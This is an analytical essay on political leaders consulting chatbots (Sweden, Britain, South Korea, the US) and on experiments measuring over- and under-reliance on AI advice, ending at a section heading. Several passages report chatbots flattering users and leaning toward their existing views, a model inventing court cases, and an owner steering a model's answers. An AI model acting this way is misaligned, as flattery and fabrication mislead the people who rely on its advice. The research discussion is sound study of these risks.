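There is enough public evidence to examine four cases, those of a Swedish prime minister, a British cabinet minister, and the presidents of South Korea and the United States. The evidence is uneven. The Swedish prime minister described his own habits to a newspaper, the British minister's chat logs became public, and the South Korean president published an answer himself, but an unnamed official is the source for the American president's questions.

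### Sweden and Britain

In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he used OpenAI's ChatGPT and the French service LeChat. Min reports in *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* that Kristersson said he used them "quite often", if only for a second opinion. As examples, he said he asked what others had done and whether "we" should think the complete opposite.

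Critics replied that Swedes had elected Kristersson, not ChatGPT. Technology experts worried that the answers could be inaccurate and that state information could end up in an American company's training data. Kristersson's press secretary said that he entered nothing security-sensitive and used the tools more as a "sounding board". Kristersson had volunteered his account of using the chatbots before anyone criticised him, which makes it somewhat more believable than his office's later assurances. But he did not say that he had used them for any particular decision.

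Asking a language model for a second opinion, or for the opposite view, is a sensible way to test what officials recommend, but it works less well if the officials have used the same tool. Kristersson said his colleagues also used AI in their everyday work. If an official drafts a briefing with ChatGPT and the prime minister then checks it with ChatGPT, the same mistake may appear in both, and their agreement would mean as little as the matching oil prices in the Hormuz models.

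Nobody has shown that this happened in Stockholm, but governments have been making it more likely by giving their staff these tools. The European Commission introduced its own tool, GPT@EC, in 2024. In the week of the Swedish dispute, OpenAI offered the entire US federal workforce a year of ChatGPT for $1.

The British case concerns Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. In March 2025, *New Scientist* reported on records of his conversations with ChatGPT, which it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Kyle had asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI, and which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience. He had also asked for definitions of antimatter, quantum and digital inclusion.

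ChatGPT was better suited to some of these questions than to others. Two experts *New Scientist* consulted were surprised by how good its definition of quantum was. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle*, expected much less of its answer to the question about businesses. The version of ChatGPT he had in mind was trained on text from before late September 2023, so at best it could give a rough average of what people had published by then. Current models can look up recent surveys, but only if somebody has surveyed the businesses. An official who worked on the subject could have told Kyle whether such a survey existed.

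The government said that ChatGPT did not replace the advice Kyle received from officials. The logs don't show whether this is true. As Willison points out, Kyle might have typed a few questions out of curiosity and then gone to his policy team, or he might have based policy on the answers. Willison didn't think Kyle should be embarrassed, and wrote that a technology secretary who failed to explore these tools would be neglecting the job.

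Other politicians have described similar habits. Tommy Tuberville, an American senator, told *The Washington Post* in August 2026 that he consulted ChatGPT on long drives to learn about Medicare and Medicaid (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*). Olle Thorell, a Swedish opposition member of parliament, used ChatGPT to write 180 questions to ministers. The ministers' staff had to answer within a set time, so his use of ChatGPT gave officials more work.

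### Contradictory answers in South Korea

In October 2026 President Lee Jae Myung wanted the heads of two new bodies, the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and a prosecution office, to attend cabinet meetings. The heads of investigative bodies had customarily not attended. The opposition objected that the agency might have to investigate the president or his ministers, and could lose its independence by joining their meetings.

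Kim Ji-yong, the first head of the investigation agency, attended on 20 October. The next day Lee published a post on X titled "I asked Gemini", in which he used an answer from Google's language model to reject the criticism. Son (2026) reports in *President uses Gemini to defend plans to invite prosecution chiefs* that the post cited the constitution and the Government Organization Act. Under the act, the president supervises the heads of central agencies, and those heads may attend cabinet meetings to discuss matters within their jurisdiction. The post called the demand to exclude them "sophistry".

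It was not obvious whose argument this was. Son attributed the words to Lee, while *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) attributed the legal point to Gemini. When a president quotes a government lawyer, the public knows whose opinion it is, and the lawyer can be asked to defend it.

Several opposition politicians then consulted Gemini too. Kim Jae-won asked whether the attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality, and received a warning that their independence might appear compromised. Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that, according to Gemini, regular attendance was inappropriate. Na Kyung-won shared a warning that presidential supervision could threaten neutrality, and accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question".

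Most of these answers do not contradict Lee's. Lee addressed whether the law allows the president to invite the agency heads, while Kim Jae-won addressed whether their presence would damage public trust. Both can be right, because a president can have the legal power to do something unwise. Yoon's answer conflicts more directly with Lee's, but whether attendance is "appropriate" depends on how one weighs independence against democratic control, which the text of the act does not settle.

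A good official would probably have noticed that the two sides were arguing about different things. The first of the analyst's tasks described earlier was to turn a leader's worry into a question. Here every politician did that alone, and each had a stake in the result.

Wording may not explain all of the difference. Han cites researchers Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, who noted in an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment that chatbots can answer identical questions differently. Suppose a language model supports a policy in 60% of its answers to a question and opposes it in the rest. If the answers are independent, a supporter who asks up to three times has a 94% chance of getting at least one favourable answer (1 − 0.4³), and an opponent has a 78% chance of getting at least one unfavourable answer (1 − 0.6³). Each could then publish a genuine screenshot that doesn't show how often the model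 gives that answer. Nothing suggests that Lee or his opponents asked repeatedly, but readers who see only one answer cannot rule it out.

Lee had been calling for the agency heads to attend since January, and one already had, so Gemini's answer came too late to inform the original decision. The day after his post, Lee said he had cited Gemini to show that his critics were contradicting basic facts and logic, not because he lacked the answer. His public relations secretary, Sung Ki-hong, said Lee "only checked facts on laws" and had not asked how to govern. If these accounts are accurate, Lee used Gemini to lend authority to a position he already held, much as politicians use a friendly expert.

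Gemini's answer lent the president little authority. Lee Jun-seok, an opposition member of parliament, asked why the country should not replace the president with Gemini. Jang Dong-hyeok, the leader of the main opposition party, announced that according to Gemini the president's suspended criminal trials should "of course" resume. Because the president had published the answer, his opponents could test it, and they did so within two days. Outsiders could not have tested an answer given in a private conversation.

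### Trump, Grok and Venezuela

In September 2026 reporters on Air Force One asked Trump about his own use of AI. He said he used it, but when they asked how, he replied, "I don't want to tell you that."

The following month, *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), published in *Time*, described a meeting that the White House had not disclosed. In December 2025, Elon Musk visited the Oval Office, and Trump spent hours asking Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company, about his own presidency and legacy. Trump was then ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he accused of smuggling drugs, and he asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) reprints the passage.

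According to an official who was present, Grok's answer described Maduro as a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and predicted that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall. American forces seized Maduro the next month, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials told *Time* that Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

There is no evidence that Grok determined the operation, as AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) also notes. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said after the raid that it had taken months of planning, so it was probably already an option when Trump asked his question. Trump must also have heard from military and intelligence officials, because he could not have carried out the raid without them. Grok's answer may still have encouraged him. No transcript is public, and the official described the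 conversation some ten months later, so even the wording of the question is uncertain.

Trump's reported conclusion is more relevant to over-trust than his question. The prediction came true, but it was easy to make because Maduro was well known to be unpopular and the prediction said only "many". In a country of nearly 30 million people, even 1% of the population, close to 300,000 people, could count as many.

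Bayes' rule gives the amount by which one correct answer should raise a leader's confidence in a model. Suppose Trump had thought Grok equally likely to be a good or a poor forecaster. Suppose also that, on a question this easy, a good forecaster is right 95% of the time and a poor one 85%. After one correct answer, the probability that Grok is a good forecaster is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%, barely higher than the 50% he started with.

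He would have learned more about the chatbot from a harder question. Suppose he had asked who would hold power in Caracas a month after the raid. If a good forecaster would get this right 80% of the time and a poor one 20%, a correct answer would have raised the probability that the chatbot was a good forecaster from 50% to 80%. A leader who gives correct answers to easy and hard questions the same weight will trust the chatbot too much after it gets a run of easy ones right.

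A leader who consults an analyst can ask who pays the analyst. In this case, unlike the others, the language model's owner, Musk, was sitting with the president, and his company could change how the model answered. Some leaders may choose a model for its politics. Vice President JD Vance told Fox News in November 2025 that he used Grok and considered it the "least woke", according to Sportskeeda's *I think it is the best*, but he did not describe using it for official work.

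### The dispute over the records

On 28 October 2026 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the leading Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to Trump about the report. In the letter, published by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), they asked whether he had been taking advice from Grok on his official duties. If so, they wrote, the questions and answers belonged to the United States and he had to preserve them. They said the same applied to his staff and advisers, and to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity.

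They gave three main reasons for concern. First, they wrote that Trump had consulted an error-prone technology, but not Congress, about Venezuela, and they mentioned a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship's cargo. Second, unsecured chatbots could expose secrets. Third, a chatbot's owner could steer its answers, as they said Musk had done with Grok. They asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November on how the president used AI, what rules covered classified information, and whether outside companies could see the conversations.

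The letter was partly a campaign document, sent six days before the midterm elections. It opened with the question of whether the story was true, but a page later presented the story as fact. The request for records is still reasonable, because the records would settle the question.

A White House official told *Politico* that the administration preserved all the records the law required, but the law's requirements were in dispute. The Presidential Records Act covers material that the president or his staff create or receive as part of their official duties. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the act unconstitutional and advised Trump that he "need not further comply". The next day the White House Counsel's Office made preservation voluntary for staff and told them not to keep text messages except in narrow circumstances.

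American Oversight's *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' account of this history. The group and the American Historical Association sued, and on 20 May Judge John Bates ordered White House staff to keep preserving records while the case continued, an order the administration appealed.

The appeals court heard the case on 16 October. *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the administration regards papers created in the White House as Trump's property, and that the dispute could reach the Supreme Court. *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records* (Hallas, 2026) and Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* both described the judges as sceptical. The judges tried to find out what limit, if any, the administration saw on a president's authority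 over his own work documents.

By early December the court appeared not to have ruled, and no reply to Raskin and Garcia or briefing for them had become public. Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, noted that the two men were in line to chair their committees if Democrats won the House. Democrats won it in November, so from January the two should be able to issue subpoenas.

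If Musk had opened Grok on his own phone, the White House might never have held a copy of the conversation. The act would arguably still apply to the answers, since it covers what a president receives as well as what he writes. But someone would have to retrieve them, which might require a subpoena to Musk's company.

A complete log would be better evidence of private advice than historians usually have. It would show the exact question and answer, and whether the president went on to ask what could go wrong. When an adviser speaks to a president alone, there may be only two recollections, and both people may have reasons to distort them. But as Kyle's logs showed, a record of what a leader asked doesn't reveal how much the leader relied on the answer.

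### Reports that software writes

Leaders can also receive a language model's work without asking for it, if an agency sends them a report written by software. In April 2026 the CIA disclosed that it had recently produced its first autonomous intelligence report. Michael Ellis, the deputy director, said the agency would build AI "co-workers" into its analysts' systems to draft assessments and look for patterns. Analysts would still make the final judgement. He expected that officers would later manage teams of AI agents.

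One report is not much evidence that the CIA is doing without analysts. "Autonomous" may describe only how the report was drafted, and an analyst may still have read it before the agency sent it out. The disclosure also doesn't establish that any policymaker used the report.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images, may have gone further. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief states, in a passage about this kind of intelligence, that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers "with minimal human involvement". This is a single sentence with no count or examples, so it supports the claim that the practice exists but not that it is common.

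Images are a sensible place to start, because an agency can check the software's work. Suppose a program counts the aircraft at foreign airfields. Analysts could first compare 1,000 of its counts with their own and find that 20 were wrong, an error rate of 2%. If the agency then sent out 500 counts a day without review, about ten would be wrong. The agency wouldn't know which ten, but it could tell a leader how often to expect a mistake. But nobody could have given Trump an error rate for answers about how Venezuelans would react to a raid.

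The drawback is that leaders may not realise that no analyst was involved. Kristersson knew that he was using a chatbot, but a minister who opens a report from an intelligence agency will probably assume that an analyst has vouched for it, and will trust it accordingly. Ellis said that analysts were still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite insights from AI. The Cipher Brief includes among its open questions how to distinguish a machine's synthesis from a person's judgement. A simpler safeguard would be to name someone the reader can call, as Lockheed-Georgia's screens did.

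Policymakers may soon question language models directly, as analysts already do. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses language models to summarise public information and lets analysts question it through a chatbot. The Cipher Brief expects policymakers to use intelligence in the same way, and argues that such platforms are beginning to make this possible. The volume of decisions also makes it harder to keep analysts in between. During the 38-day American air campaign against Iran, AI helped to process information for strikes on roughly 13,000 targets, or about one every four minutes. These were targeting decisions, not advice to a president, but no staff of analysts could have written a considered assessment of each.

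### Adding advice or replacing it

In the four cases, the evidence suggests that leaders consulted chatbots as well as their officials. This gives a leader one more source, which may be good or bad. If leaders consulted a chatbot instead of officials, they would also lose whatever the officials would have said.

| Leader | Other advice | When the chatbot came in | What the leader did with the answer |
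|---|---|---|---|
| Kristersson | His government and its officials | While considering policy, by his own account | Treated it as a second opinion |
| Kyle | Officials, according to the government | While learning about his subject | Unknown |
| Lee | His staff; he said he already knew the answer | After the decision | Published it to answer critics |
| Trump | The officials who planned the raid, and Musk in the room | The month before the raid | Unknown, though it reportedly impressed him |

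None of the four is known to have dismissed an adviser or refused a briefing because a chatbot was available, but all of them had reason to deny it if they had. Critics in Sweden and South Korea mainly complained that the leader was letting a machine govern, and a leader facing that complaint would naturally reply that the chatbot only gave a second opinion.

Replacement is also easy to miss because it can happen one question at a time. Kyle kept his officials, but when he asked ChatGPT to define antimatter, he presumably did not ask one of them too. He probably lost nothing by that. When he asked why businesses were slow to adopt AI, he may have missed hearing from an official that the department had a survey under way, or that the answer depended on which businesses he meant. ChatGPT replaced a full briefing on the subject if its answer satisfied him and he never requested one, but supplemented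 the briefing if he later received one. The logs would look the same in both cases.

A department could look for this by counting the factual questions its minister sends to officials before and after getting a chatbot. A fall would show which subjects the minister no longer discussed with anyone, but it would not prove that the advice had got worse, since many of the missing questions might be as simple as the one about antimatter.

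Governments can also lose expert advice by closing the offices that supply it. A closure would count as AI replacing the experts if leaders then took the office's questions to a language model, or if the government closed the office because it expected leaders to do so. The closure alone would not show this, because governments also close offices to save money or to get rid of unwelcome opinions.

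Current evidence suggests that software has replaced analysts most inside the agencies, where it may now do work that an analyst would once have done or at least reviewed. This has attracted less attention than leaders' own chats with language models, perhaps because politicians don't use the agencies' software themselves.

None of the four leaders is known to have used a language model to run a decision model. Kristersson wanted comparisons and contrary views, Kyle wanted explanations, and Lee wanted a legal argument. Trump came closest, because he asked for a forecast, but he reportedly received a general statement about public feeling, with no numbers and no assumptions he could have asked to change. So far, no leader is publicly known to have asked a language model for a more exact forecast, such as how many hospital beds an epidemic will fill.

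## Do people with less expertise trust AI advice more?

The public evidence about leaders' own chats with language models does not show how much they relied on the answers. In an experiment, researchers know who received each piece of advice, whether it was right and whether the person followed it. The experiments on this question included cadets, soldiers and senior officers, but no heads of government.

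*Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, a state of mind, from reliance, a behaviour. A minister with ten minutes before a vote may act on a chatbot's answer without much trusting it, while another may praise the chatbot and ignore its advice. Over-trust is a matter of reliance, so what people do is better evidence of it than surveys of how much they say they trust AI.

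Researchers usually ask people for an answer, show them some advice and let them change their minds. If the answer is a number, they can calculate how far each person moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a minister guesses that an epidemic will fill 2,000 hospital beds, a chatbot estimates 6,000, and the minister settles on 5,000, the weight of advice (the share of the gap the minister moved) is 3,000 / 4,000, or 0.75. Whether that is too much depends on how accurate the chatbot is compared with the minister, and one answer is not enough to tell. Researchers therefore count how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. The same person can make both mistakes, so a low rate of one does not imply a low rate of the other. Psychologists call unwarranted rejection of a machine's advice "algorithm aversion".

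### Nine thousand people and a picture of an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the recommendation at random to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They also chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

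Horowitz and Kahn also measured participants' knowledge of AI with two quiz questions, their familiarity by whether they had heard or read about AI, and their experience by whether they had programmed or used AI applications. The table shows how likely people were to switch their answer after advice from the algorithm, according to the researchers' fitted equations.

| Background in AI | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
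|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a moderate background switched most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The curve is less certain at high scores than it appears in the table. In the fitted equation, a combined score of *b* changes the log-odds of switching by 1.289*b* − 1.547*b*². (The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of switching and the chance of not switching.) If the probability of switching is 20% at a score of 0, it rises to about 25% at 0.42 and falls to 16% at 1. But the highest score in the sample was 0.86, for which the equation gives about 19%. The people with the strongest background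 in AI therefore relied on it about as much as those with the weakest. Few people scored near the top, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

The plain averages rise and then fall, so the hump is not only a product of the equation, whose squared term forces a curve. Still, the peak is only about five percentage points above either end, and everything the researchers measured about participants did little to predict who would switch.

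The curve also doesn't distinguish participants who trusted the algorithm too much from those who had good reason to switch. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by following an adviser with "extensive testing and training".

### How the curve compares with the certainty trough

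MacKenzie's curve plots doubt and Horowitz and Kahn's plots reliance, so they have opposite shapes, but both show confidence highest in the middle and lower at the ends.

The two studies have different people at each point, though. At the near end, MacKenzie has engineers who had watched missiles miss, whereas the highest scorers in the aircraft experiment had answered quiz questions, read about AI and perhaps written some code. MacKenzie's doubters at the far end had reasons to oppose the missile, while Horowitz and Kahn's lowest scorers had little exposure to AI. In the middle, air force planners had careers that depended on the missile, while survey participants had no stake in the algorithm.

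The trough's horizontal axis mixes knowledge with loyalty. The aircraft experiment measured only knowledge, and found that it has a small effect even when nobody has taken a side. It did not test loyalty, which may have a larger effect on a leader who has announced an AI programme.

### The same test on army cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

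The cadets were much less likely to follow bad advice. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to identify the aircraft, they switched to the algorithm's answer about 8% of the time when it was wrong, compared with about 18% for the public. These estimates adjust for age, sex, attitudes to AI, background in AI and practice scores. The paper's other figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The real gap may be wider, because a person whose first answer is already wrong cannot switch to the same wrong answer, and the public probably started with more wrong answers.

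The cadets knew more about AI than the original 9,000. About 14% of them answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with fewer than 0.3% of the earlier group, and West Point teaches its students about AI. But background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis included the other differences. The analysis tested only for a straight-line effect, so it would have missed a hump like the one in the first experiment. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, with 77% right in practice against 52%, but the practice score did not predict these errors either.

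The experiment cannot distinguish between the remaining explanations. Military training may teach people to stick to a careful identification, or cadets may have taken the task more seriously because they expect to do something similar in real life. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the public, and had probably seen chatbots make mistakes by then.

The cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing, whereas the public switched about equally often in both cases. Kahn and her colleagues' interpretation of this as well-calibrated trust is fair only up to a point, because the advice was wrong just as often under either description. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing that was no guide to accuracy. A minister who hears from a supplier that a tool has been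 thoroughly tested may be in the same position.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups were more prone to under-trust than to over-trust. Those figures look too high. Whether the advice was right was random, so the cadets should have received correct advice in about half of their 516 trials, or 258. Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections. If all of those were real rejections, the cadets must have at first misidentified almost nine in ten of the aircraft for which they received correct advice, which does not fit their practice scores. The count probably includes cadets whose first answer already matched the advice and who had no reason to change it.

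### Knowing the subject and knowing AI

A health minister who trained as an epidemiologist and one who used to run a software company have different expertise, so they would notice different problems. The epidemiologist would see that a forecast with more infections than people was impossible. The software executive might ask whether the language model had run an epidemic model or only written something that resembled its output. Neither would know that the doubling time came from another country unless the answer included that information. An analyst who had built or run the epidemic model would know, and would usually know epidemiology as well.

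The aircraft experiment offers a small test of how subject knowledge and background in AI affect trust, using practice scores as a proxy for subject knowledge. Participants who got every practice aircraft wrong switched their answers more than 25% of the time after advice from the algorithm, compared with about 18% for those with perfect scores. Skill made about as much difference as background in AI.

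Knowledge of AI and skill at the task also interacted. Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done badly during practice and then switched from a wrong answer to a right one, or the other way round. About half of the switches were improvements among those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. Knowing about AI may therefore help people who are weak on the subject to choose when to take its advice, although there must have been few such people in the group with the most AI background.

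Skilled participants were less careful with human advisers. When the adviser was an analyst with extensive training, participants switched about 24% of the time, regardless of their practice score. Half of these analysts' recommendations were wrong too, so an expert intermediary can cause over-trust as well as check it.

Subject experts can catch errors in AI advice, but they do not always check for them. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. The lawyers knew how to look up a case but evidently didn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias in medical diagnosis, and notes that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

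Studies of AI literacy among ordinary users have produced conflicting findings. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported in the *Journal of Marketing* in 2025 that people who knew less about AI were typically more receptive to it, apparently because it seemed magical to them. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use AI on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Participants with more technical knowledge of AI judged their own performance less accurately.

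These results are compatible because Tully and her colleagues studied people's willingness to use AI, while Fernandes and her colleagues studied people's confidence in the finished work. A leader who knows little about AI might turn to it more often, and one who knows a lot might be too confident in the results. Neither study compared people who knew the subject matter with people who didn't.

### What lay users can tell from an answer

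In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could judge an answer from its wording. They recruited 301 Americans online and showed each person 40 questions with a language model's answer and explanation. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see.

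Participants overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM2 50%. A person who expected a chatbot to do as well as it does on everyday questions would have been too confident, even without misreading anything.

The other main finding is about how well participants could tell the models' right answers from wrong ones, a measure that does not depend on how hard the questions were overall. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants who read the models' normal explanations were more confident in the right one about 59% or 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained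 useful information about which answers to doubt, but little of it reached participants through the explanations.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a problem for leaders who ask for more detail as a precaution. Adjusting the wording to match the model's certainty helped people judge the answers better.

Steyvers and colleagues also had participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's answer. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so people without knowledge of the subject did slightly worse by overruling the model than they would have by always accepting its answer. Their excessive confidence in the model did little damage in this experiment because their only alternative was to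 guess. A minister usually has other options, and one who knew that an answer had only a 55% chance of being right could wait for more data or call someone.

The study had no expert group, so it cannot show that experts would have judged the answers better, though that seems likely. UC Irvine (2025), where most of the researchers worked, quotes Steyvers as especially concerned about critical decisions, but nothing in the experiment was critical to the participants.

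An answer can also mislead by what it leaves out. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had 200 Americans plan four events, including a staff retreat and a camping trip, and offered them advice from ChatGPT. Everyone who accepted saw the same text, from which the researchers had removed an important step. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. In a second study, with 300 people, the researchers randomly chose who received advice. Receiving it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

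Planning a camping trip is very different from planning for an epidemic, and most adults know more about camping. If people overlook a missing step in a familiar task, a minister could easily fail to notice that a forecast omits the faster doubling time. The extra self-confidence may matter as much, because a leader who feels well prepared has less reason to ask an official for a second opinion.

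### A chatbot in place of a person

While the experiments so far mostly compared users with one another, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared advisers. Participants decided on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot, with another person, or with nobody. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. The chatbots gave more facts and justified their recommendations more often. Yet the donations did not differ between the three groups.

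This experiment illustrates why stated trust is weak evidence of reliance, but it is less useful for judging what happens when a leader replaces an analyst with a decision model. Nothing suggests that the human advisers were specialists. Donation decisions also have no correct answer, so the experiment could not have detected over-trust even if the chatbots had changed people's minds.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that people who talked to an ordinary chatbot made less polarised choices, on average, than people who had no chatbot. The study had 1,500 participants, who each made ten decisions drawn from thirty kinds that economists and other social scientists often study. Some had no chatbot, some had an ordinary one, and some had one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot did lean towards whatever the participant was already inclined to do, and it was more agreeable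 and flattering than not in all thirty tasks. The finding is relevant here because leaders who avoided their experts in earlier crises usually wanted a particular answer, and a chatbot that flatters its users might seem likely to make this worse.

Perhaps even an agreeable answer includes considerations the person had not thought of. Most of these participants could also change their minds without anyone noticing, which President Lee could not have done after publishing Gemini's opinion to refute his critics.

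### Soldiers and senior officers

Some of the best evidence that people trust AI advice too little comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close copy of an AI system that recommends military targets. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel (abstract reprinted in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system (Shereshevsky, 2026, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*). The difference was largest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

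The researchers found no automation bias, and Shereshevsky criticises legal scholars for assuming that soldiers will simply approve what a machine recommends. He also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations, one of which is that approving fewer strikes does not show that participants judged them more accurately. If the AI and the intelligence officers were equally reliable, participants may have trusted the machine too little or the officers too much.

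Soldiers may also behave differently in a war than in a study. A reader of Schneier's blog pointed to reports that Israeli operators in Gaza sometimes approved an AI system's targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the initial reporting was probably wrong, and that the approvals reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. If so, the operators were following a rule, and it was whoever set the rule who may have trusted the system too much. A leader who never looks at an AI system can still over-trust it by requiring too little checking from others.

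Rejecting a machine's output can be disastrous too. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and her colleagues, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

The participants closest in seniority to a head of government were officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the military picks its generals and admirals. Most were between 36 and 55 years old. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed them in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of a large war in which the Army adopts a new AI technology, and rated how much they trusted it. Lushenko varied nine features at random, including the technology's precision, its purpose, how many civilians died and who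 regulated it, so that the effect of each feature can be estimated separately.

The officers' trust rose with the AI's precision, as well-calibrated trust should, but the rise was modest. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for an AI of moderate precision, 0.62 for substantial precision and 0.70 for maximum precision. One step on the original five-point scale equals 0.25 on this one, so the total rise was less than half a step. The officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more if it was not fully autonomous.

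The survey supports Lushenko's conclusion that officers do not defer uncritically to machines, but only as a description of what officers say about AI they have never used. It did not test whether they would spot a wrong answer, and it included no civilians or junior officers for comparison.

### From these participants to a head of government

None of the experiments compared a leader who questions a language model alone with an expert who questions the same one, which is the comparison that matters most here. The cadet study comes nearest, because it compared a trained group with an untrained one on advice that was known to be wrong, but its cadets were about 22 and were identifying aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public partly by arguing that fairly junior personnel would do this task, "rather than elites working in the White House".

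Leaders differ from the public in ways that could make them trust AI advice more or less. Most have spent a career listening to people who want something from them, which may make them slow to believe confident advice from an unfamiliar source. They may also overrate their own judgement, and the aircraft experiment suggests that people who feel competent take less advice. Taking less advice protects a leader from a bad model's mistakes, but it also means benefiting less from a good model. Leaders also answer for their decisions in public, which might make them check advice more carefully or want an authority to cite.

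The age of the language models matters more for some findings than for others. Horowitz and Kahn used only a labeled recommendation, not a working AI system, so their results do not depend on what the technology could do, although they date from a time when few people had talked to a chatbot. Steyvers and colleagues used models that were often wrong on the questions chosen. Current models would get many more of those questions right, so the same level of confidence that was excessive in the study might now be justified.

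Better models could make over-trust more common. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. But people using a better model could still make fewer mistakes overall. Suppose an old model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and a wary user catches half of the errors, so the user acts on 20 wrong answers. If a new model gets only four wrong, a user who has stopped checking acts on all four, which is a fifth as many mistakes.

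That trade-off is worthwhile for most work. For a head of government, it depends on which four questions the model gets wrong. A misspelled ambassador's name does little harm, but if the model is wrong about how fast a new virus is spreading, the minister in the earlier example could lose twelve days of preparation.

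## Can a language model give a leader the warnings an analyst would give?

A minister who receives a projection can ask a current language model what would make it wrong, and will usually get a sensible reply. The model can put a probability on its answer, list the assumptions and argue the opposite case. It can also rerun an epidemic projection with a hundred different doubling times in a few minutes. Analysts have known since the 1950s that they should do these things, but auditors still find that many don't, often because each extra run takes time, a reason that mostly no longer applies.

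A language model also has no office to defend and, unlike the KGB's London station, no headquarters to please. Its developer has a product to sell, and the company's owner may have political interests, but neither is likely to care which bomber the Air Force buys. On most questions of that kind, they may well have less reason to slant the answer than an official whose budget depends on it.

### Forecasts compared with professionals'

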